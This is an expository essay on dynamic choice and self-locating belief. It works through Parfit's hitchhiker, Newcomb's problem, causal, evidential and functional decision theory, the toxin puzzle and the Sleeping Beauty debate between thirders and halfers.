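# Self-locating belief and updating across time in Parfit's hitchhiker, Sleeping Beauty and related puzzles

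## Plans, updates and self-locating belief

Parfit's hitchhiker is a decision problem about a traveller who will die in the desert unless a passing motorist drives her to town. The motorist predicts people's behaviour very accurately and will take her only if he predicts that on arrival she will withdraw money from an ATM and pay him. She has good reason to plan to pay while she is in the desert, but paying gains her nothing once she is safe in town.

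Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, belongs to a family of puzzles in which a plan looks best beforehand but carrying it out looks wrong when the time comes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), a person has a dynamic choice problem when each of her choices seems well suited to her concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly. In several of these puzzles, the later agent also does not know what day it is or which of several copies she is, so philosophers disagree about what she should believe as well as what she should do.

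Conflicts between plan and act also arise from a more familiar cause, a change of taste. Ulysses, in Homer's story, would most like to hear the Sirens freely and then sail home to Ithaca. He foresees that their song would change what he wants and keep him on their island for good, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, despite the humiliation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the case to separate three styles of planning. A naive chooser takes whatever path looks best now and assumes she will keep to it. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from what she expects to want at each later point, as Ulysses does. A resolute chooser sticks throughout to the plan she first judged best. Edward McClennen and Mark Machina defended resolute choice, but *Decision Theory* questions whether it makes sense to speak of someone choosing against her own preferences, all things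 considered.

The hitchhiker differs from Ulysses because her goals do not change. She wants to live and to keep her money both in the desert and in town. She also need not be weak-willed, like a smoker who lights a cigarette while thinking that she ought not to. She may walk past the ATM after a careful calculation that she fully endorses. Her information has changed, however, because she now knows that she is in town. Whether that can justify dropping the plan depends on how an agent should respond to what she learns, which requires a few definitions to explain.

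A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a speaker who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will survive until his next conference presentation, and is less confident that the presentation will go well.

*Conditionalization* is the standard rule for changing credences. An agent's new credence in a claim equals her old credence in it conditional on what she has learned, which is her old credence in the claim and the evidence together divided by her old credence in the evidence. Someone who has lost her keys might give credence 0.5 to their being in her coat, 0.3 to the kitchen and 0.2 to the car. If she searches the coat thoroughly and finds nothing, her credence in the coat falls to 0 and the other two grow in proportion, the kitchen to 0.3/0.5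 = 0.6 and the car to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does, possibly at random, for each thing she may observe. "Buy bread if the queue is short, go home if it is long" is a policy with two entries. The second entry is part of the policy even if the queue is never long, so a policy also specifies what the agent would do in situations that may never arise.

The *ex ante value* of a policy is its expected value calculated before the puzzle begins, when every course of events is still possible. Suppose a traveller can insure her luggage for $20, and without insurance she has a 3% chance of losing $1,000. Ex ante, insuring is worth −$20 and not insuring is worth −$30. If she insures and comes home with her bags, she learns that the $20 bought her nothing, but insuring is still the better policy ex ante.

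A *self-locating belief* is a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. Someone who wakes from a nap and wonders whether it is three o'clock or five lacks a belief of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) takes its leading example from John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart only when he came to think "I am making a mess".

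David Lewis gave a purer case, in which two gods know every fact about their world but neither knows which god he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. People often compare what the gods lack to the "you are here" arrow on an otherwise complete map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking this metaphor too literally, since Perry had failed to place himself among the messy shoppers of the world but was not lost in space or time.

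Self-locating beliefs are a problem for conditionalization. An agent who conditionalizes never gives up a certainty. This is reasonable for a claim like "the coin landed heads", which doesn't change from true to false, but not for "it is nine o'clock", which a person watching a clock should be certain of at nine and reject a minute later. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the rule clearly inadequate for self-locating claims. He and Christopher Meacham arrived at the same replacement. Schwarz argues that, like conditionalization in the traditional setting, the new rule uniquely maximizes expected accuracy under the usual idealizations and protects the agent from sets of bets, spread over time, that together lose her money whatever happens. How to update self-locating beliefs was a popular question from roughly 2005 to 2015.

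### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

Expected value can mean more than one thing, and the standard illustration is a problem that Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes it this way. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A powerful predictor has already predicted her decision. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted one-boxing and left it empty otherwise.

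Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on her performing it. If the predictor never errs, the conditional expectation is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so she one-boxes. If he is right with probability q whichever way she chooses, the expectations are $1,000,000 × q for one-boxing and $1,000,000 × (1 − q) + $1,000 for two-boxing, so she still one-boxes as long as q exceeds 0.5005.

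Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), she should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Her choice cannot change the contents of the opaque box, which the predictor has already filled or left empty. If p is her credence that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes.

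If she could have bound herself before the prediction, and the predictor had based the prediction on that commitment, both theories would have favoured committing to one-boxing, because the commitment would have caused the predictor to fill the box. But Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, CDT favours two-boxing from every vantage point after she is born. They therefore judge policies evidentially, by how well someone with the policy can be expected to fare, and on that measure the ex ante optimal policy is to one-box.

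### Why plan and later choice normally agree

Most decisions contain no such conflict. For example, a woman hears a weather forecast each morning and then decides whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it causes her 3 units of bother, and walking in the rain without it causes 10. On half of mornings the forecast is for rain, and it then rains with probability 0.8. On the other half the forecast is for dry weather, and it then rains with probability 0.1. Carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor is evidence of it, so CDT and EDT give the same figures.

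She can compare whole policies in advance, or she can wait for the forecast, conditionalize on it and pick the better act. Carrying the umbrella is worth −3 whatever the forecast. Leaving it at home is worth −8 after a forecast of rain, when her credence in rain is 0.8, and −1 after a dry forecast. So if she waits, she carries it only after a forecast of rain. If she plans in advance, she has four policies to compare. Each entry in the table is the value of an act after a forecast multiplied by 0.5, the probability of that forecast.

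| Policy | Rain forecast | Dry forecast | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Never carry | −4 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Carry only after a rain forecast | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Carry only after a dry forecast | −4 | −1.5 | −5.5 |

The best policy is the one she would have followed anyway, and this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The ex ante value is a sum with one term for each forecast, and her decision about dry mornings appears only in the dry-forecast term. So she can maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately. The 0.5 in front of a term scales the values of both acts equally, so it doesn't change which act is better.

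In general, write o for an observation, w for a way the world might be, P for the agent's credences at the outset and U for the payoff. The ex ante value of a policy is then

V(policy) = Σ over o of P(o) × { Σ over w of P(w | o) × U(w, policy(o)) }.

The part in braces is the expected payoff of the act the policy prescribes after o, calculated with her credences conditionalized on o. Choosing the best act for each o is therefore the same as conditionalizing on o and then choosing the best act.

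Okasha (2012), in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, gives a full proof that a policy that picks the best act conditional on each signal does at least as well ex ante as every other policy, and that a policy that picks a worse act after even one signal of positive probability does strictly worse than the best. He is interested in natural selection, and his example is a foraging animal. There is no predator with probability 1/2, a snake with probability 1/3 and a leopard with probability 1/6. A signal reliably warns the animal of a predator but doesn't indicate which kind. If the animal ignores the signal and always stays put, it can expect 5 offspring. If it flees at every warning, which is the cautious response because it rules out the worst outcome, it can expect 5.67. But conditional on a warning, the probability of a snake is 2/3, and climbing a tree gives 8/3 expected offspring, compared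 with 4/3 for fleeing. An animal that climbs when warned and otherwise stays put can expect 6.33.

Earlier arguments by Peter Brown and Patrick Maher assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility after updating, and concluded that she should update by conditionalization. Okasha drops that assumption and concludes that no other pairing of an update rule with a choice rule can do better, judged by the original credences, than conditionalizing and maximizing expected utility. Peter Hammond reached a related result for decision trees, in which choices and discoveries alternate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that only an agent who both maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes can plan to follow any path that looks optimal at the start.

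The sum assumes expected utility theory, in which the contribution of an outcome in one state of the world does not depend on what the same option would have yielded in another. Many people's preferences violate this assumption. In the Allais paradox, people tend to give more weight to an extra 1% chance of winning nothing when the alternative is a certain $2,400 than when the alternative is also unlikely to win. Such preferences alone can lead someone to reject her own earlier plan. The agents in the puzzles discussed here all maximize expected utility, so their conflicts with their plans have a different source.

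It lies in the payoff term, U(w, policy(o)), which contains a single act, the one the agent performs after her observation. Writing the payoff this way requires two assumptions.

One condition is *no spillover*, meaning that what the agent does after one observation affects payoffs only in the worlds where she makes that observation. Suppose that the woman with the umbrella has an aunt who knows her character perfectly. On every morning with a forecast of rain, the aunt gives her 3 units if she is someone who would also have carried an umbrella on a dry forecast. "Always carry" now has an ex ante value of −3 + 0.5 × 3 = −1.5, which is better than the −2 from following the forecast. But on a dry morning she can't receive the gift, so the calculation with updated credences is the same as before, −1 for leaving the umbrella and −3 for carrying it. The best plan therefore has her carry the umbrella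 on a dry morning, but when that morning comes she prefers to leave it, even though her tastes are the same and she has updated correctly.

She would do better if she never heard the forecast, because she would then carry the umbrella every day and collect the gift. This reverses a well-known result of I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that an agent who conditionalizes and maximizes expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on her decision. In the original example, which had no aunt, hearing the forecast raised her expected value from −3 to −2.

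The other assumption, *no repetition*, is that the agent faces each observation at most once in any world. Suppose the woman leaves the house twice on some days and once on others, hears the same forecast each time, and cannot remember whether she has already been out that day. On days with two outings, one entry in her policy now determines two acts, but the formula accounts for only one. It is also no longer clear what her credences should be at the door, because she is uncertain which outing this is as well as what kind of day it is, and conditionalization was not designed for self-locating uncertainty.

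Every puzzle discussed below breaks at least one of these assumptions. The hitchhiker's conduct in town affects what happens in the desert, because the motorist drives on without her if he expects her not to pay, and she then never reaches town. Sleeping Beauty is the simplest case of repetition: experimenters wake a woman either once or twice and erase her memory in between. Newcomb's problem is harder to classify. The agent sees the boxes only once, but her policy affects the payoff twice, through the prediction and through the choice itself. Whether that is repetition depends on whether the prediction counts as an occasion on which she chooses, as it might if the predictor simulates her.

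## Parfit's hitchhiker and the payment at the ATM

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other motorist, a stranger, and offers him a great reward for a lift home. He can only promise to pay later, and he cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying the reward would be worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay. The stranger can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

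The traveller might try to escape by deciding to keep his promise. Parfit replies that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the traveller does decide to pay, he must believe that he will stop being someone who never knowingly acts against his own interests.

Parfit used the case to examine the *self-interest theory*, on which it is rational for each person to do whatever would be best for himself. Someone who follows this theory perfectly can still fare worse than a trustworthy person. Parfit did not think that this refuted the theory. Its followers aim for their lives to go well, and this aim does not require them to be never self-denying if that makes their lives go worse. So a traveller who could make himself trustworthy would be irrational not to. Parfit compared him to a patient who dies because he ignores his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate; the patient's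 death is no objection to the advice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later wrote the version that most people now discuss. In the passage quoted on the LessWrong forum page *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is running out of water and will soon die. The motorist is Paul Ekman, who is extremely good at reading tiny facial expressions, and both of them are perfectly selfish. He will take her to town if it is in his interest, and he asks whether she will give him $100 from an ATM once there. Yudkowsky's later statement of the problem, also titled *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, raises the payment to $1,000. In it, the motorist also asks whether she has really thought through what she will do, and whether she is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will think another in town. These questions make it hard for her to sincerely intend to pay while in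 the desert and then change her mind.

The puzzle assumes that the hitchhiker cares only about her life and her money, so she won't pay out of gratitude or because she promised, as many readers feel she should. It also assumes that the motorist can't enforce the debt and that the hitchhiker's reputation won't suffer if she doesn't pay.

### How accurate the motorist has to be

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) value rescue at $1,000,000, set the price at $1,000 and suppose that the motorist is right 99% of the time. If death in the desert counts as $0, a *payer*, someone who would pay on reaching town, has a 99% chance of getting there and paying $1,000, so her expected value is 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. A non-payer gets there only if the motorist misjudges her, so her expected value is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

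The motorist could be much worse at his job. If he is right with probability q about either kind of traveller, being a payer is better when

q × $999,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000,000,

which means that q must exceed 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. At exactly 50% his judgement is worthless and a non-payer does slightly better, with $500,000 against $499,500. Wapner (2024), writing about a related puzzle, reports that current estimates of the accuracy of lie detectors run from 0.70 to 0.80. At 0.70, a payer expects $699,300 and a non-payer $300,000.

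Being a payer is still better even if the motorist takes pity on most non-payers. Suppose he picks up 90% of non-payers and 91% of payers. A payer then expects $909,090 and a non-payer $900,000, because one extra percentage point in the chance of rescue is worth $10,000 to her, far more than the $1,000 payment. With the original 99% motorist, she would do better as a payer for any payment up to about $989,900.

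### Why she refuses once she is in town

Suppose the motorist has taken her to town and she is standing at the ATM. She conditionalizes on the fact that he picked her up, and her credence that she is alive and in town goes to 1.

If she follows CDT, she compares what each act would cause. The motorist has already picked her up, and neither paying nor refusing can change that. Paying would leave her with $999,000 and refusing with $1,000,000, so she refuses.

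If she follows EDT, she compares what she should expect given each act. In Newcomb's problem this led her to leave the $1,000, because taking only the opaque box was good evidence that it was full. Here, paying would be evidence that the motorist had expected her to pay, but she can see that she is in town and already knows that he rescued her. The expected values are again $999,000 for paying and $1,000,000 for refusing, so she refuses.

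EDT would favour paying if she had to choose before learning whether he had decided to take her. Suppose that, after he has studied her face, she must authorise or forbid a payment that will leave her account only if she reaches town. Given that she authorises it, he is 99% likely to be taking her, so her expected value is $989,010, compared with $10,000 if she forbids it. CDT still favours forbidding it, because if p is her credence that he has decided to take her, authorising is worth p × $999,000 and forbidding is worth p × $1,000,000. So a follower of EDT refuses at the ATM because she has observed that he took her, whereas a follower of CDT would have refused even without that observation.

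In the desert, she can foresee that she will refuse to pay, so she cannot honestly say that she will. The motorist notices this 99 times out of 100 and drives on without her. Under either theory, she would bind herself to pay before he looked at her face if she could, because this would cause him to take her.

The hitchhiker has not made a mistake about the evidence at any point. She also knows who she is, where she is and what time it is. In the desert she was unsure whether the motorist would take her, but that is uncertainty about what the world is like, and ordinary conditionalization handles it. On this plain reading, the puzzle does not involve self-locating belief. It would do so only if the motorist predicted her choice by simulating her, because she might then be the simulation.

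The conflict comes from the payoffs. In the umbrella sum, the probability multiplying each term was the same whatever the woman did, but the hitchhiker's policy affects how likely she is to observe that she is in town and how likely she is to observe that the motorist has left her behind.

| Policy | Probability of reaching town | Value once in town | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 | $999,000 | $989,010 |
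| Refuse | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

At the ATM she compares the figures in the third column, where refusing is better by $1,000, whereas beforehand she compares the products in the fourth. Maximizing each term separately no longer maximizes the sum, because the probability in the second column depends on the act.

The no-spillover assumption fails because being a non-payer loses her the ride in worlds where she never reaches the town. She stands at the ATM at most once, so the no-repetition assumption holds.

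### Theories on which she pays

Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, under which an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, instead of which act would. They compare the hitchhiker and the motorist to two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048. To work out what would follow from a different answer, you have to imagine that answer on both screens. In the same way, when the hitchhiker considers refusing, she should imagine her procedure returning "refuse" for the input "I am in town". The motorist, who is good at anticipating that procedure, would then probably have left her in the desert. So even at the ATM she compares an expected value of $989,010 for paying with $10,000 for refusing, and she pays, though she doesn't believe that paying causes the earlier rescue.

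An agent who follows Yudkowsky's earlier *timeless decision theory* reasons in much the same way. As Yudkowsky puts it, she considers that if her algorithm had returned "refuse", she would have died in the desert. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that was best ex ante, whatever she has learned since. Under that policy, she pays when she sees that she is in town, and seeing the town doesn't change the calculation that made the policy best.

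An agent who follows functional decision theory uses the observation that she has reached the city to work out which of her decision procedure's outputs she is now determining. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) uses it to rule out the worlds in which the driver left her in the desert, so her decision leaves out the harm that comes from being disposed to refuse.

Whether a functional agent pays depends on how the motorist predicts her behaviour. If he picks up sunburnt travellers only because he has noticed that they usually pay, he may be right fairly often, but her sunburn doesn't depend on her decision, so she has no reason to pay him. In general, she needs to know what else would have been different if a fixed procedure had returned a different output, which is like asking what else would be different if 6288 + 1048 came to something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares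 concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of this, and they call working out such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In the hitchhiker's case the answer seems clear enough, because the story specifies that the motorist is anticipating her decision.

### Rational to be a payer, or rational to pay?

Everyone in this debate agrees that the traveller is better off being the kind of person who pays, but they dispute whether this makes the payment itself rational. Parfit thought it did not. He held that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it, and he called this "rational irrationality".

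Parfit's main example takes an idea from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. Giving in might not help, because the robber may kill the whole family anyway so that they can't identify his car. The man swallows a drug that briefly makes him very irrational, and he reels about the room inviting the robber to go ahead. Threats are now useless against him, so the robber can only leave. Parfit says that taking the drug was rational but that the man's behaviour under its influence is not. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker should make herself trustworthy if she can, and her payment at the ATM is an irrational act that she has good reason to put up with.

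The robbery is not quite parallel to the rescue, though, because the robber responds to the man's drugged state, while the motorist tries to predict whether the hitchhiker will pay. In a later version, Parfit stipulates that the robber sees the man take the drug, so nothing the man does afterwards makes any difference. If the hitchhiker had a trustworthy character but would have walked past this ATM, a good predictor would probably have left her behind. So her payment is not just an unwelcome by-product of her being a payer. Parfit could answer that the motorist has already made the prediction by the time the hitchhiker reaches the ATM, and that nothing she does now can change it. That is true, but a functional decision theorist can accept it and still deny that she should hold the prediction fixed when she imagines refusing. They disagree about which facts an agent should hold fixed when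 she compares her options, and the hitchhiker case doesn't settle that.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a theory can be the right account of rational choice if its followers have reason to abandon it at the first opportunity. Parfit had already rejected this inference, arguing that a theory could be true even if everyone would be better off not believing it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal decision theorists Burgess and Joyce accept that a rational agent's plans and later acts can conflict.

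David Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion to Parfit's. His theory is *constrained maximization*. As Darwall summarises it, a person should keep mutually beneficial agreements in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat. Otherwise, she should maximize her own utility. People who accept this theory do better because others will make agreements with them. Gauthier inferred that it is the correct theory of rational conduct, and therefore that the hitchhiker is rational to pay.

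In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) replies with a story about two people on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The victim makes himself into someone who ignores threats, which should protect him because his companion can see the change. Then the companion forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gives him a coconut. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire, the victim should keep the coconut and die.

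Gauthier at first accepted this result. He later added the condition that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. Parfit then supposed that the disposition had earlier saved the victim's life. Its past benefits outweigh its present harm, so even under the new condition he should die for a coconut. Parfit suggested that Gauthier retreat further and say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is in one's interests.

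The hitchhiker pays under both of Gauthier's formulations, because her trustworthiness has just saved her life. Under the formulation Parfit offered him, she keeps her money, because being trustworthy helped her in the desert but only costs her money in town. Parfit makes the same point about promises in general, saying that Gauthier shows at most that trustworthiness benefits us while we are negotiating an agreement, and the negotiations may be over by the time we have to honour it. The coconut case is also awkward for the updateless agent if ignoring all threats was her best policy ex ante.

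Gauthier's best reply comes from an exchange with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence. Lewis thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack and yet irrational to retaliate. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit objected that the policy requires only the intention, and that the actions are side effects. Deterrence is a hard case for Gauthier because the time to retaliate comes only after the policy has failed. The hitchhiker is an easier case for him because she pays when her policy has worked, and the motorist gave her the ride because he expected her to pay.

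McClennen's resolute chooser also pays, because she keeps to the plan she made in the desert. Here too, the worry is that she chooses against her own preferences. If she cares only about her life and her money, she prefers at the ATM to keep the $1,000. If she also cares about carrying out her plans, paying is easy to explain, but she is no longer the selfish agent of the puzzle. A defender of McClennen could answer that her reasons don't have to depend only on her preferences over outcomes, and that a plan can give her a reason to act simply because she adopted it and has since benefited from it. That seems more plausible for the hitchhiker than for someone who regrets a plan that never did her any good. Resolute choice also requires her to have made a plan. If the motorist had read her face before she thought about the ATM, she would have no plan to keep, whereas an updateless agent would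 still pay.

A sophisticated chooser asks instead what she will do in town. She predicts that she will refuse to pay, so she rules out the plan "promise, ride and pay". She then looks for a way to bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did. A device that bound her to pay would raise her expected value by $979,010. Without one, she has a 1% chance of survival. Her reasoning is sound if her later choice is beyond her control. The objection is that she will make that choice herself and, unlike Ulysses, will have the same goals then as now, so it is odd for her to treat her refusal as a fixed obstacle. She can respond that deciding now to pay achieves nothing unless it changes what she will have reason to do at the ATM.

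### The toxin puzzle

The puzzle closest to the hitchhiker's problem is one in which the reward depends on an intention. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She need not drink it, and if she forms the intention, the money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink. Alfred Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, observes that she seems to have an excellent reason to intend to drink and no reason to drink.

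At midnight she has the same difficulty that Parfit's traveller had with his promise. She knows that tomorrow afternoon, whether or not she has the money, drinking the toxin will only make her ill for a day. If she is sure that she therefore won't drink it, she can't intend to, and so she can't win the money. An agent disposed to carry out such plans can form the intention, but she then has to drink the toxin when the million is already in the bank.

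The verdict that one should intend to drink the toxin and then not drink it does not carry over directly to the hitchhiker's payment at the ATM. The billionaire rewards a state of mind at midnight, so someone who sincerely intended to drink and changed her mind at breakfast would keep the money. The motorist cares about whether the traveller will pay at the ATM, and if he can foresee a change of mind he will leave her in the desert. How easily she could intend to pay, be rescued and then not pay depends on whether he can see only what she now intends, as in Parfit's original story, or can also foresee what she will do.

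The toxin puzzle also helps to test our intuitions, because drinking the toxin benefits nobody and refusing to drink it betrays nobody. If paying the motorist seems sensible and drinking the toxin seems absurd, part of the difference may be moral. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect something similar when they compare the hitchhiker's choice with Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which a predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. They regard the two choices as equivalent, yet the most common view is that the agent should take both boxes. They point out that a hitchhiker who didn't pay would be betraying someone who saved her life. This weakens the intuitive case for paying, but it doesn't affect the calculation that payers fare better.

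### A motorist who never errs

If the motorist is right 99% of the time, a few non-payers reach town, and we can ask what they do there. If he is never wrong, no non-payer reaches town, and it is unclear what "refusing in town" describes. Chris Leong points out in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* that supposing a committed non-payer is in town then contradicts the description of the problem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so we could prove any claim about what she would do.

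EDT also behaves strangely here. As Yudkowsky and Soares define it, an agent ignores any act that has probability 0. A hitchhiker who is in town and certain that the motorist never errs must give refusing probability 0, so she pays because no other act is left. If the motorist errs once in a million times, she can consider refusing, and she refuses. Such a large change in behaviour from such a small change in his accuracy suggests that the definition breaks down when an act has probability 0, and that she has not found a reason to pay.

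One repair is to assume a tiny error rate. Leong imagines that someone draws a number from 1 to 10,000, and that the motorist picks up everybody if the number is 1 and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if the number was 120, we can make sense of what a non-payer would have done in town had it been 1. Leong thinks this is not enough, because an agent may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from one who very occasionally errs. Another option is for the motorist to check whether the traveller could coherently be in town at all. But then it is hard to say what she commits to when she commits to refusing to pay in an impossible situation.

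In his own solution, Leong treats the hitchhiker as a procedure that takes a sequence of observations as input and returns an act. The observations include the rules of the problem, followed by "I was in the desert" and "now I am in town". If the motorist is perfect, a non-payer will never receive this sequence, but her procedure would still return "don't pay" if given it, just as a program has a definite response to a file that nobody will ever open. The perfect motorist correctly predicts this response. No contradiction arises, because nobody has to suppose that a non-payer is actually in town.

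This fits the definition of a policy as a rule with an entry for every observation, including those the agent will never make. Leong noticed afterwards that updateless decision theory already used something very similar, and he describes his contribution as mainly exploring a seldom-examined part of that theory. His method works well for the hitchhiker because it is easy to say what she would observe in town. He is less confident about cases such as "What if the 1000th digit of π were even?", where the method keeps the supposition consistent but gives little guidance on how to solve the problem.

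## Sleeping Beauty and what she should believe on waking

On Sunday, experimenters tell Sleeping Beauty what they are going to do. They will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her briefly on Monday and let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they will wake her briefly on both days. After each waking they will give her a drug that makes her forget it, so a Tuesday waking will seem exactly like a Monday one. Nobody will tell her what day it is. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

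When Beauty wakes, she doesn't know what day it is. Unlike the hitchhiker, who knew where she was and had to decide what to do, Beauty has nothing to decide unless someone offers her a bet.

Arnold Zuboff devised an early version of the Sleeping Beauty problem in the mid-1980s, with many days instead of two. If the coin lands one way, the sleeper wakes every day, and if it lands the other way, she wakes on a single day picked at random. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein included a similar case as Example 5 of their 1997 paper on the absent-minded driver. Adam Elga published the problem in 2000 under the name Robert Stalnaker had given it. Winkler writes in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* that it had prompted about a hundred articles by 2017, and judges that 1/3 has become the dominant answer. People who answer 1/3 are called *thirders*, and those who answer 1/2 are called *halfers*.

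### Elga's argument for 1/3

On waking, Beauty could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. Elga compares them two at a time.

Suppose she learns that the coin landed tails. It is now either Monday or Tuesday, and she can't tell the two wakings apart, so she should think them equally likely. Learning "tails" ruled out the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Monday, but gave her no reason to favour either of the two tails possibilities over the other. So she should also have given those two equal credence before she learned it.

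Suppose instead that she learns that it is Monday. The experimenters wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could just as well toss it on Monday night. In that case the fair coin has not been tossed yet, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. By the same reasoning as before, she should have given equal credence to "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" before she learned the day.

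All three situations therefore get the same credence, which must be 1/3, and the coin landed heads in only one of them.

Elga also appeals to frequencies. If the experimenters run the procedure 100 times, they will wake Beauty about 150 times, and about 50 of those wakings will follow heads. Burock (2022), in *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided*, replies that the result depends on how one averages. In a single run, the proportion of her wakings that follow heads is either 1 or 0, each with probability 1/2, so the expected proportion is 1/2. If an experiment consists of two tosses with their wakings, the expected proportion is 5/12. With three tosses it is 31/80, and it approaches 1/3 only as the number of tosses grows. The arithmetic is correct but gives every experiment the same weight, however many wakings it contains. Thirders think that each waking should count equally, so the calculation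 doesn't persuade them.

Most of Elga's critics attack the step about Monday. Burock points out that if the experimenters toss the coin on Monday night, Beauty learns that it is still untossed when she learns that it is Monday, which she wouldn't if they had tossed it on Sunday. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, extends this objection in a defence of 1/2 that grew out of a debate about probability in quantum mechanics. When the toss is on Sunday, Zhang assigns a credence of 1/2 to heads-and-Monday and 1/4 to tails-and-Monday, so learning that it is Monday raises Beauty's credence in heads to 2/3. A thirder would reject those starting credences.

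The objection also has an awkward consequence. When the toss is on Monday night, "it is Monday" and "the coin is untossed" are true at the same wakings, so the second adds nothing to the first. If Beauty should give heads a credence of 1/2 while the coin is untossed, and she conditionalizes, Elga's argument works in that version. Someone who accepts this and still answers 1/2 for the Sunday version must say that Beauty's credence on waking depends on which night the coin is tossed. Even David Lewis, Elga's first opponent, agreed that the timing should make no difference.

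### Lewis and the double halfers

Lewis replied to Elga in 2001, arguing that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2, as it was on Sunday. She already knew then that she would wake at least once, so in his view waking gives her no new evidence relevant to the coin. He agreed with Elga that if the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely, so tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday each get a credence of 1/4.

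When Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she rules out the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed tails. Her credence in heads rises to (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. If the experimenters don't toss the coin until that night, she is twice as confident that it will land heads as that it will land tails, although she knows it is fair. Lewis acknowledged that this was puzzling, but argued that learning it is Monday gives her evidence about the future.

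*Double halfers* want to avoid this result but keep Lewis's starting point. They hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and stay 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads on waking | Heads after "it is Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
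| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Double halfers start from the same credences as Lewis, so they can't reach the last column by conditionalizing. One alternative is the *halfer rule*. Beauty first discards any course of events that her evidence excludes and rescales the rest. She then divides the credence of each one among the days it could still be. "It is Monday" excludes neither heads nor tails, so both keep 1/2, and the 1/4 that was on tails and Tuesday moves to tails and Monday.

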